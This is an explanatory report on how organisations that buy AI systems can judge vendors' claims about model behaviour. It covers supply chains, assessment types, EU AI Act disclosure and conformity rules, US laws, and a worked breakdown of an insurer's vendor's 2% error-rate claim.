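# Vendor Claims and Independent Evidence about How AI Models Behave

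## Who knows what about an AI system in use

Organisations that use artificial intelligence commonly buy it rather than build it. A hospital, city government or insurance company signs a contract with a software firm, which has often built its product on another company's model. The buyer is responsible for what the system does to patients, residents or customers, but most of what it knows about how the system behaves comes from the seller.

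A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, and a *vendor* is whoever supplies the system. A *self-attestation* is a vendor's statement that its system has some property, with or without test results to support it. *Independent evaluation* is testing by a party that chooses its methods and reports its findings without undue influence from the vendor. Whether a deployer can rely on self-attestation or needs independent evaluation depends a good deal on what each party can see of the system.

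Insurance is a reasonable example of the problem. The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds were already using generative AI, though mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. The insurers relied heavily on outside suppliers, either buying finished products or building on models that others had trained. The risk they named most often was inaccurate output.

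A hypothetical insurer, added here to the 347, sells home and motor cover in several languages and buys a customer-service assistant that answers questions about policies. The vendor, also hypothetical, built the assistant on another firm's model and states that fewer than 2% of the assistant's answers misstate a policy. The insurer has to decide whether to believe that claim.

### From developer to vendor to deployer

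The assistant's supply chain begins with the developer of a *general-purpose model*, which can be used for many tasks and which vendors build into particular products. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call one organisation "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work; the recipient is "downstream". They used more than 13,000 public documents to map links among about 9,700 organisations, and the resulting network looks more like a web than a chain. OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, a supplier of models and the operator of a chatbot. Still, a chain of developer, vendor and deployer describes a single purchase well enough.

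Many of these chains start with the same few model families. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent AI agents, products that carry out tasks with software tools as well as answering questions. Nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

The *system prompt* is the standing instructions the vendor places before every conversation. In the insurer's case, the three firms would typically see the following.

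| | Developer | Vendor | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and methods | Yes | What the developer publishes or agrees to share | The same, or less |
| Developer's internal tests | Yes | The published part | The published part |
| System prompt and product design | At most as traffic, within its contract | Yes | Only if the vendor shows them |
| Vendor's tests of the assistant | No | Yes | What the vendor hands over |
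| Policy documents, customers, staff rules | No | What the insurer supplies | Yes |
| Live conversations | At most as traffic, within its contract | Often, through logs | Yes, if it keeps logs and reads them |

Developers publish limited information about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before on a somewhat different set of indicators, and training data and computing power were among the most opaque subjects. Developers tend to publish test results, often in a *system card*, a document that reports the developer's tests of a model at release. But no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This matters to everyone who uses a model or builds on it, because a model can score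 well on questions that were in its training data and do worse on new ones.

Vendors pass even less information on to deployers. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks vendors to complete a "FactSheet" of 23 open questions about their AI products. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) read 39 completed FactSheets and found no performance results in 21. Another reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but, much like our insurer's 2%, the figure came with no account of the questions used in the test. These gaps are not all due to secrecy, because a vendor that rents its model from a developer may not know what went into the training data. Some FactSheets simply referred to the third parties on whom the vendor relied.

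Vendors also lack knowledge that their customers have. According to *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of bought-in software that flags students at risk, the vendor knows the input features, the training data and the optimisation target, the institution knows its students and its duties towards them, and the contract keeps each side's knowledge out of the other's decisions. Staufer and colleagues describe much the same split with HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which a customer will use an agent, and the customer cannot inspect the behaviour of the underlying model.

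The last row of the table is about what happens in real use. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the deploying organisation holds whatever information exists about this, and that in many cases no one collects any. Even an organisation that owns the records may need the vendor's help to retrieve them. The paper cites Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside developer to answer data requests about the agency's own system and so failed to give the state's auditors credible, complete and timely data.

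### The model, the product and the workplace

People use "the AI" to mean the model, the product or the deployment. The model is what the developer trained. The product is the model together with the vendor's system prompt, filters, tools and *retrieval* (software that looks up passages in a set of documents and passes them to the model). The deployment is the product as one workplace has configured it, with that workplace's documents, customers and staff.

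*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes a system's behaviour as *B = f(M, S, C)*, where *M* is the model, *S* is the scaffolding around it (prompt, memory, retrieval, interface, tools) and *C* is the context (users, task, oversight). Testing *M* alone is enough to determine *B* only if *S* and *C* stay fixed or make no difference. The paper gives the example of two hypothetical clinical assistants built on the same model, which no test of that model alone could tell apart. When someone asks about a drug interaction, one answers directly, while the other follows instructions to collect the patient's history, medications and allergies before recommending anything.

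The same scaffolding can affect models differently, so a vendor that tests its prompt on one model can't assume the results will hold after switching to another. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three leading models with four kinds of scaffolding and had coders rate 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffolding had produced them. A prompt designed to help users check the answers raised one model's rating on that quality to the top of the scale but had no measurable effect on another model.

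A chat product used by hundreds of millions of people can also behave differently from the underlying model. Most benchmarks test models through an *API*, a programming interface that developers provide so that other firms can use the model. The public mostly uses the same model in a chat window, where the company adds its own prompt and moderation. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety to one OpenAI model through both the API and the chat window. By each route, they asked every question three times with web search on and three times with it off, for 4,812 responses in all. With search off, the chat window was slightly less accurate than the API. Turning search on cut accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and on one of the two question sets it reversed which route was more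 accurate. The system also answered some questions by one route that it refused by the other.

The two routes differed in accuracy by only 2 or 3 points, and benchmark questions are very different from questions about flood cover. But the insurer's vendor promises an error rate of just 2%, so a difference that a benchmark researcher would call modest could double it.

Evidence from medicine suggests that, of the things that change between a vendor's product and a workplace, the documents given to the model matter most. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compared 34 models with evidence supplied in different ways. When clinicians wrote clean evidence for the models to work from, all 34 became more accurate and made fewer high-risk errors. A single distracting statement in that evidence raised the number of dangerous and overconfident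 answers before accuracy had fallen much. One automated retrieval set-up recovered the accuracy but not the safety. At the insurer, last year's policy booklet could cause the same problem if it were left in the folder with this year's, and the vendor's test would have missed this because its folder held no outdated documents.

Kalkar and colleagues say that every finding has an *evaluation boundary*, meaning the version, configuration, users and use to which it applies. A finding should not be applied automatically to another setting, and a new version of the model should be reexamined. How much checking is worthwhile also depends on the boundary. The same model may draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and perhaps only the screening warrants an outside evaluation.

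Tests of the model are still useful to a deployer. If a model handles Hungarian badly, products built on it will probably struggle in Hungarian, and it takes less work for one laboratory to discover that than for a thousand customers to discover it separately. Staufer and colleagues note that evaluators can concentrate their effort because the products rely on so few models. But testing tends to stop at the model. Only 4 of the 30 products they studied had a system card about the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

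### Who does the checking, and what a check amounts to

People trading in ordinary goods long ago developed terms for who is assessing a product, and the AI field has borrowed them loosely. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines three types. A *first-party* assessment is done by the organisation that provides the thing being assessed. A *second-party* assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a buyer. A *third-party* assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in it. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency NIST, treats government separately because of its role in enforcing regulatory requirements.

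The vendor's 2% figure is first-party, and a test by the insurer's own staff would be second-party. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who acts for the vendor and under its control is still doing first-party work, and a consultant whom the insurer controls is doing second-party work.

AI auditors do not always use these terms this way. In an interview for Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, the researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock described second-party auditors as people who almost always sign non-disclosure agreements and so cannot publicise the problems they find. Those auditors sound like contractors to the audited company rather than its customers, so an insurer that reads "second-party audit" in a brochure would need to ask who hired the auditor. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the people and organisations that do such work, found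 AI audits so poorly defined that outsiders have difficulty verifying any claim that a product has been audited.

The kind of check matters as much as who does it. A *test* determines some characteristic of a thing by a set procedure, such as asking the assistant 1,000 questions and counting the wrong answers. In an *audit*, someone gathers information and compares it with requirements set beforehand, which may or may not involve a test. An auditor could confirm that the vendor has a written testing policy, and that staff follow it, without asking the assistant any questions. *Certification* is a third party's formal statement, after a review, that the thing meets the requirements. *Accreditation* is a similar statement about the certifier's competence.

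A supplier may make its own formal statement, which ISO/IEC calls a declaration. ISO/IEC (2004) lists the supplier's declaration, alongside second- and third-party statements, as something the market uses to increase confidence. A supplier should not call it "self-certification". Electropedia, an online technical vocabulary, marks that term as deprecated in its entry for *first-party attestation* because it invites confusion with the work of certification bodies. The bare claim of "fewer than 2%" falls short even of a declaration, because nobody has said what counts as misstating a policy or how anyone checked.

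Security and management certificates such as SOC 2 can also mislead, because they cover how a company runs itself rather than how its models behave. Kuehnert and colleagues found public agencies using them as a rough guide to a vendor's general practices because the agencies had nothing comparable on model behaviour. The insurer's question is about behaviour, so answering it requires *behavioural evidence*, which means records of what a model or system did under stated conditions.

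ISO/IEC also distinguishes *verification*, which confirms a claim about results already obtained, from *validation*, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An outsider might verify that the vendor counted 19 wrong answers in 1,000 and still have no grounds for expecting the same error rate when the insurer's customers use the system next spring. *Assurance*, meaning justified confidence in a claim, needs both verification and validation, and someone accountable for judging the evidence.

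### What the insurer needs to find out

The vendor has offered one number. Before it lets the assistant talk to customers, the insurer needs to know at least these things:

- How often does the assistant misstate a policy here, with these documents and these customers? And how badly? A wrong telephone number and a wrong answer about whether a burst pipe is covered both count as one error.
- Does the rate differ between groups of customers and between languages? Suppose nine conversations in ten are in English, with 1% of answers wrong, and the tenth is in Polish, with 10% wrong. The overall rate is 1.9%. The vendor's claim is true, and Polish speakers get ten times as many wrong answers.
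- Does the assistant ever act beyond its authority? It might promise to pay a claim, waive an excess or change the details on an account. An error rate for answers leaves such actions out altogether.
- Does any of this change over time? The developer may update the model, the vendor may rewrite the prompt, and the insurer itself will issue new policies.

There are good reasons to ask the vendor how a system behaves. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), acknowledged that an organisation assessing its own system benefits from better access to the relevant material, and that internal evaluation was then more mature than independent evaluation. A vendor can test every version before release and fix the problems it finds. Outsiders typically arrive later and see less, and Costanza-Chock objects that third-party auditors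 have the least access of all. Some public commenters also warned NTIA that mandatory publication would lead companies to examine themselves less thoroughly.

However, a vendor has an interest in how its own system is judged. NTIA concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be sufficient, since organisations may judge themselves more forgivingly than outsiders would. This interest matters even when the evidence is accurate. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes court disputes over TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. A California court refused a defendant access to the program's source code, partly because peer-reviewed validation studies already existed. In a later case, a New Jersey court looked at who had written such studies, and the program's developer was an author of six of the seven.

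The insurer is not neutral either. It wants the savings, and it may have signed the contract and told the call centre before anyone proposes a test. A second-party test catches things that a vendor has no reason to look for, but the people who run it may also want the 2% figure to be right.

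## What the law makes vendors disclose and deployers show

The most detailed law on checking vendors' claims about AI systems is the European Union's AI Act, which dates from 2024 and changed in July 2026. Under the Act, an organisation that puts an AI system on the market under its own name is the *provider* of that system, and a firm that trains a general-purpose model is the provider of that model. Most of the duties on testing and disclosure concern *high-risk* systems, so a deployer first has to find out whether it has one.

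### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

Two annexes to the Act determine which AI systems are high-risk. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. Annex III lists uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and courts and elections. These include credit scoring and software that sifts job applications. The insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

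A system with a listed use can still be exempt from the strict rules if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for someone else's assessment. The provider must write down its reasons, register the system and give the reasons to the authorities if they ask. Systems that profile people are not eligible for this exemption. For all other listed systems, the vendor makes the first decision about whether the strict rules apply to its own product.

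The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Sources give different adoption dates, probably because adoption took several steps. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, the day it was signed. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

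The amended Act also exempts older systems. If a provider put a type and model of system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new units until then. Software that vendors rework every few months may not stay exempt for long, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that buys a hiring tool in early 2028 can't assume that the rules apply to it, and should ask when that version first went on sale.

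The European Parliament and Council blame the delay on late standards and late national authorities. *Harmonised standards* are technical standards that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal lists one, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. In July 2026 these standards were still behind schedule. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". Until either the standards or the specifications are available, providers have no agreed way to measure accuracy, so two vendors could each report an honest percentage that a buyer couldn't compare.

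### What the instructions for use must contain

Every high-risk system must come with *instructions for use*, and Article 13 sets their minimum content. The European Commission's *Article 13* page, which carries the text as of 27 July 2026, requires:

- the provider's identity and contact details, and those of its EU representative if it has one;
- the system's intended purpose;
- its level of accuracy, with the metrics used, and its robustness and cybersecurity, as "tested and validated and which can be expected", plus any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change them;
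- known or foreseeable circumstances, in proper use or predictable misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output;
- when appropriate, its performance for the particular people or groups it is meant for;
- when appropriate, specifications for the input data, and relevant information about the training, validation and testing data;
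- where applicable, information that helps the deployer interpret the output;
- any changes to the system that the provider had already planned when it assessed conformity;
- the measures for human oversight;
- the computing resources needed, the expected lifetime, and the maintenance, including software updates;
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

For a deployer, "which can be expected" is the most useful phrase on the list. It requires the provider to state the level of performance the customer can expect in use, not just report that the system once scored 98% in a laboratory. This comes close to what ISO/IEC call validation. The provider must also name the conditions under which that level would not hold. If the insurer's assistant were a high-risk system, the vendor would have to explain what its 2% figure measures and probably warn that outdated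 policy booklets make it worse.

The definition of "intended purpose" also helps the buyer, because it includes uses described in the provider's promotional and sales materials. A vendor whose brochure promises accurate answers in six languages would struggle to argue later that it intended the system only for English.

The list is weaker on differences between groups, because providers must give those figures only "when appropriate", and in practice the provider will be the first to judge that. Until someone objects, a vendor could publish a single overall figure that hides much worse performance in Polish. Article 13 also doesn't require providers to state the number of test cases, the margin of error or who marked the answers.

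The provider must have much of that information on file. Annex IV requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to include the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, measures of potentially discriminatory impact, and test logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people. This documentation is for the authorities and any outside assessors. The deployer gets the accuracy figure but can see the test report it came from only if a contract allows it.

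### What deployers must do with them

The European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to use the system according to these instructions and to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. Where deployers control the input data, they must keep it relevant and representative. They must tell workers before using such a system in the workplace, and tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them.

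Deployers must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If they have reason to think that even correct use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. They must immediately report any serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to property.

The duty to keep logs is the one most likely to produce evidence of how a system behaves. Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If a vendor hosts the whole service, the deployer may not control any of them.

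If EU financial services law already regulates a bank's or insurer's internal governance, following those rules counts as meeting the monitoring duty, and the firm keeps the logs with the documentation those rules require. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it also means that how closely an insurer monitors its system's outputs depends on rules that weren't written with language models in mind.

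Deployers often assume that the vendor's paperwork covers them. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma describes readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations and finds the same five things missing: a list of the AI systems in use, written reasons for classifying each one, named people responsible for oversight, proof that someone keeps the logs and can retrieve them, and an incident plan. Sharma runs a consultancy, and the article's August 2026 deadline is out of date, but its reading of Article 26 is sound. Four of the five items are records of how an organisation runs itself, so a deployer could have them all in order without knowing how often its system is wrong.

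Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use an Annex III system. It binds public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* speaks of insurance entities more generally, but the article itself is limited to those uses. The assessment has to describe:

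- the process in which the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often;
- the groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific harms they may suffer;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The deployer sends the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products, using a template that the EU's AI Office is to supply. The deployer must update the assessment when circumstances change. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one done by the provider.

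None of these duties requires the deployer to test the system. The deployer must take into account what the provider disclosed under Article 13 when it describes the likely harms, and must use the same information for any data protection impact assessment. Suppose a life insurer buys a pricing tool that is described in its instructions as equally accurate for men and women. The insurer copies the claim into its fundamental rights assessment and its data protection assessment, and monitors the tool against it. The claim now appears in the instructions, both assessments and the monitoring records, but every appearance relies on one measurement by the vendor.

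### Who checks the figures

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, accuracy and oversight. Depending on the system, the provider does the assessment itself or brings in an outside assessor.

Annex VI sets out the procedure that providers carry out themselves, called *internal control*. The provider checks that its quality management system follows the rules and examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the product complies. It then checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale match the documentation. Finally, it signs a declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility.

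Under Annex VII, the assessor is a *notified body*, which a national authority has vetted. The body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and where relevant it gets full access to the training and test data. It can ask for more evidence or more tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. Its certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products, and it carries out periodic audits.

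| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1) | Provider or notified body, as the provider chooses, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| All other Annex III uses, including hiring, exams, credit, welfare, and life and health insurance | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I | As the product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
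| Everything else | Nobody | – |

The second row of the table matters most to deployers. The European Commission's *Article 43* page lists internal control as the procedure for everything in Annex III except biometrics. When an employer reads an accuracy figure in a hiring tool's instructions, it is quite possible that nobody outside the vendor has tried to reproduce it. The authorities can ask for the test reports later, but the law does not require an outside check before the sale.

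Internal control still requires much more than a marketing claim. Providers must test the system before they sell it, against metrics and thresholds set in advance, so a vendor can't lawfully decide what counts as passing after running the test. Someone must also sign the test reports. There is a practical case for internal control too. The Act lets the Commission extend notified-body assessment to the other Annex III uses, but requires it to consider how well internal control is working and whether the notified bodies have the capacity. The European Parliament and Council cite delays in national arrangements for conformity assessment as one reason for postponing the rules, so compulsory outside assessment of every hiring tool would probably have produced a long queue.

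The provider of a biometric system can choose internal control, which means assessing the system itself, only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. The standards are late, and if neither exists, the provider must go to a notified body. The delay doesn't change the procedure for hiring tools, which their own providers still assess.

A buyer may also read too much into a notified body's certificate. The body starts with the provider's documents and has to run its own tests only if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, so a system can be certified without anyone outside the company having tested it.

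### What the model's developer owes

The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose model underneath a product. They have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 53 gives three audiences different amounts of information. The AI Office and national authorities can request the full technical documentation, including the results of the developer's evaluations. Companies that intend to build on the model get less documentation. The public, which here includes deployers that buy a finished product, gets a summary of the training content.

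Annex XII sets the minimum for the companies that build on the model. They learn:

- which tasks the developer intends the model for, and what kinds of system it can go into;
- the acceptable-use policy, the licence, the release date and the means of distribution;
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the software versions and other tools needed to integrate the model;
- the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
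- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the developer curated them, where applicable.

This list doesn't include test results. The vendor of the insurer's assistant could receive everything in Annex XII and still not know how often the model misreads a contract. The vendor has an argument for requesting test results, because Article 53 also requires that the package give builders "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The developer can answer that some of the detail is a trade secret, which the same article protects. Developers of open-source models don't have to provide the package unless the model carries "systemic risk".

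Vendors of high-risk products will have more leverage with their suppliers, because Article 25, as amended, requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply.

The Act classes the most capable models as posing "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It does not require them to use outside evaluators. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

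The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own testers. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The European Parliament and Council note that such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, though a developer may rely on one that the Commission has found adequate.

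This is the closest EU law comes to calling for independent evaluation of a model, but it does little for most deployers. The code mainly covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model and large-scale manipulation. An outside team could examine all of these thoroughly without learning how the model answers questions about burst pipes.

### Other countries

Elsewhere the law requires less. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) collected rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting from twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that are important markets or regulators but have no frontier developer. Sixteen address at least three of these four areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty on developers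 to evaluate their models. Almost none of the public evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings.

This is a working paper, and its count of provisions gives a minor guideline the same weight as a statute. Its main finding is still plausible. Duties tend to fall on deployers, purchasers and platforms because regulators already had authority over them for other reasons. Those organisations are then responsible for models that someone else built in another country.

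Schwab and colleagues also report the argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the documentation, giving European customers the full version and everyone else the bare minimum. If so, a buyer in Toronto or Nairobi could reasonably ask for the European version, since the vendor has already written it.

The main US disclosure laws are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of these developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of third-party evaluators. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Schwab and colleagues point out that the law's central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", have no direct counterpart in the EU's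 rules. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has terms close to California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both laws produce public documents, but those documents are about disasters. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was closer to what deployers need. It covered decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and insurance, and would have required developers to tell deployers how they had evaluated a system and what its known limits were. Legislators postponed it to June 2026 and reopened the text for revision, so summaries of the 2024 version are no longer a reliable guide to what the law requires of vendors in Colorado.

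An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it. An agency that can't see inside the system must test it another way, such as by sending queries and observing the outputs. A December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, directs agencies to collect documents such as system cards from the vendors of language models. The duty to test is stricter in one respect than anything Article 26 requires of a European employer, because the buyer must examine the system's behaviour.

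### What the insurer can demand

Annex III doesn't list home and motor cover or answering customers' questions about policies. Sharma sensibly includes the routing of insurance claims among the uses that need a proper legal analysis. But the insurance entry mentions only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. On the facts so far, Articles 13, 26 and 27 don't apply to the assistant and won't in December 2027 either.

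A few lighter duties do apply, though none concerns whether the assistant's answers are correct. The insurer must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The vendor must design the assistant so that customers know they are talking to a machine, and must mark the text it generates in a machine-readable way. Systems already on sale in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement.

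The insurer's position would change if it bought a tool for pricing life cover that fell under the new rules:

| Evidence | Home and motor assistant | Life-pricing tool under the high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure, metric and known limits | Contract | Law |
| Performance for particular groups | Contract | Law, "when appropriate" |
| Test questions, marking rules and test reports | Contract | Contract, though the authorities can ask for them |
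| Logs that the vendor holds | Contract | Contract, though the instructions must explain logging where relevant |
| The developer's information about the model | Contract, through the vendor | Contract, through the vendor |
| A test by someone independent | Contract | Contract |

Other laws may strengthen the insurer's position. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to insurers since January 2025, requires contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit. The insurer decides whether a chatbot that explains excesses supports such a function, though its supervisor can dispute that decision. If it does, the insurer must obtain a right to inspect, but it still has to work out what to inspect and pay for the inspection.

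The 2026 amendments also help an insurer that wants to run its own tests. A new Article 4a lets deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and it covers systems that are not high-risk. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. Read literally, the article lets the insurer check whether the assistant serves disabled customers worse, but stops it from giving the same records to an outside evaluator.

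The insurer would have the strongest right to test the assistant if it started using it to price life cover. That would make the insurer the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, which it would rather avoid. Under Article 25, the original vendor would then owe it technical documentation, an account of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing and validation. The vendor can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that customers are not to change the system into a high-risk one, and most vendors will presumably do so.

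## How to read a vendor's evidence

The insurer asks the vendor for the evidence behind the 2% figure and receives a folder of documents. No law requires the vendor to prove the figure, so the folder contains whatever the vendor already had, plus a form its sales staff filled in for this request. Most such folders contain some of the following.

| Document | Who writes it | What it can establish |
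|---|---|---|
| System card | The model's developer | What the developer tested before release, and the results it chose to publish. It rarely covers products built on the model |
| Model documentation | The model's developer | Version names, intended uses, accepted inputs and some known limits |
| Instructions for use | The vendor | What the product is for and, if EU law classes it as high-risk, the accuracy a customer can expect |
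| Completed questionnaire | The vendor | What the vendor will put in writing for this buyer |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | That the company has a working system for managing its use or development of AI |
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm | That the company has suitable controls over security and sometimes related matters |
| Contractual warranty | The two sides' lawyers | What the vendor owes if a stated fact turns out to be false |

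Test results can appear in the system card, the instructions or the questionnaire, but often these documents contain none. A warranty settles who pays if the assistant does worse than promised, but gives no information about how the assistant behaves. A vendor that will sign one probably has some confidence in the performance figure it promised.

### Certificates are about the company

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. To be certified, a company must satisfy an outside body that it assigns responsibility for AI, assesses the risks and reviews its own performance. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so two certified vendors could sell assistants that get 1% and 10% of their answers wrong, as long as both follow their procedures. Each certificate also has a stated scope, which may cover one office or product line and leave out the assistant.

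In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. Security is always included, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. Even when processing integrity is included, the accountants examine the company's controls and don't normally test whether its chatbot gives accurate answers. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period of months. The full report lists any exceptions the accountants found, so it is much more useful than a badge on the vendor's website.

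Both documents are worth having. The insurer's customers will type personal details into the assistant, and a SOC 2 report is better evidence about the risk of leaks than anything in a system card. A vendor that properly controls changes to its software can usually identify the version it tested. But certificates are not a substitute for evidence about how the assistant behaves.

Vendors seem to publish evidence of compliance more often than results of safety testing. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 facts about each of 30 agents, mostly from public documents, and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. They found at least one compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001, for 25 of the agents, but internal safety results for only 5 and third-party testing for 3. HubSpot lists SOC 2 among the certifications for Breeze and had an outside firm test the product's defences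 against intruders, but it published neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents themselves and received substantive comments on only four. Some vendors may therefore have results that they show to customers under a confidentiality agreement, and a buyer can ask whether they do.

### Taking one claim apart

Seven questions are usually enough to find out what a figure like "fewer than 2%" means. The vendor's replies below are invented but plausible.

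1. **Which version did the vendor test?** It ran the test in March and moved the assistant to a newer model in September, so the figure belongs to a product it no longer sells. The insurer should ask for the model's exact name, the version of the system prompt, and any results since the change.

2. **With which settings and tools?** Settings include the *temperature*, which controls how much a model's answers vary, and the limit on their length. The main tool here is retrieval. The vendor gave the assistant one current policy booklet to search, whereas the insurer will load forty, several of them nearly identical.

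3. **Which questions did it ask?** The vendor's staff wrote them in English, working from an earlier customer's help page. None came from a real caller. If the vendor won't hand over the whole set, a random fifty would still give the insurer a good idea of how hard the questions were.

4. **How many?** There were 1,000, and the vendor counted 19 wrong answers, or 1.9%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true error rates that fit this count, runs from about 1.2% to 2.9%. The test is therefore consistent with the claim but doesn't establish it. The whole interval would fall below 2% only with 11 wrong answers or fewer. A test of 100 questions with one wrong answer would fit a true rate above 5%.

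5. **Who scored the answers?** A second language model marked them, and staff then reread the ones it had marked wrong. Rereading those answers removes false alarms but can't find errors that the marking model missed, so it can only lower the count. The insurer could ask its own claims handlers to reread a sample of the answers marked right.

6. **What did the vendor leave out?** The assistant passed 300 of the 1,000 questions to a human, and the vendor counted all 300 as correct. Among the 700 that the assistant did answer, 19 errors make 2.7%. Whether the claim is true now depends on whether "I'll pass you to a colleague" is an answer.

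7. **What would the vendor owe if the figure were false?** At present, probably nothing. The figure is in the brochure but not the contract, and the contract excludes any promise made outside it. The insurer could ask for a warranty that gives the figure, the way to measure it and a remedy, such as a refund or the right to leave.

The vendor hasn't lied, and its test has some value. In that test, an earlier version of the assistant got 19 of 700 English answers wrong, on questions its makers wrote and with a marking method that probably missed some errors. This is much more informative than "fewer than 2%", and the insurer learned it without running its own test.

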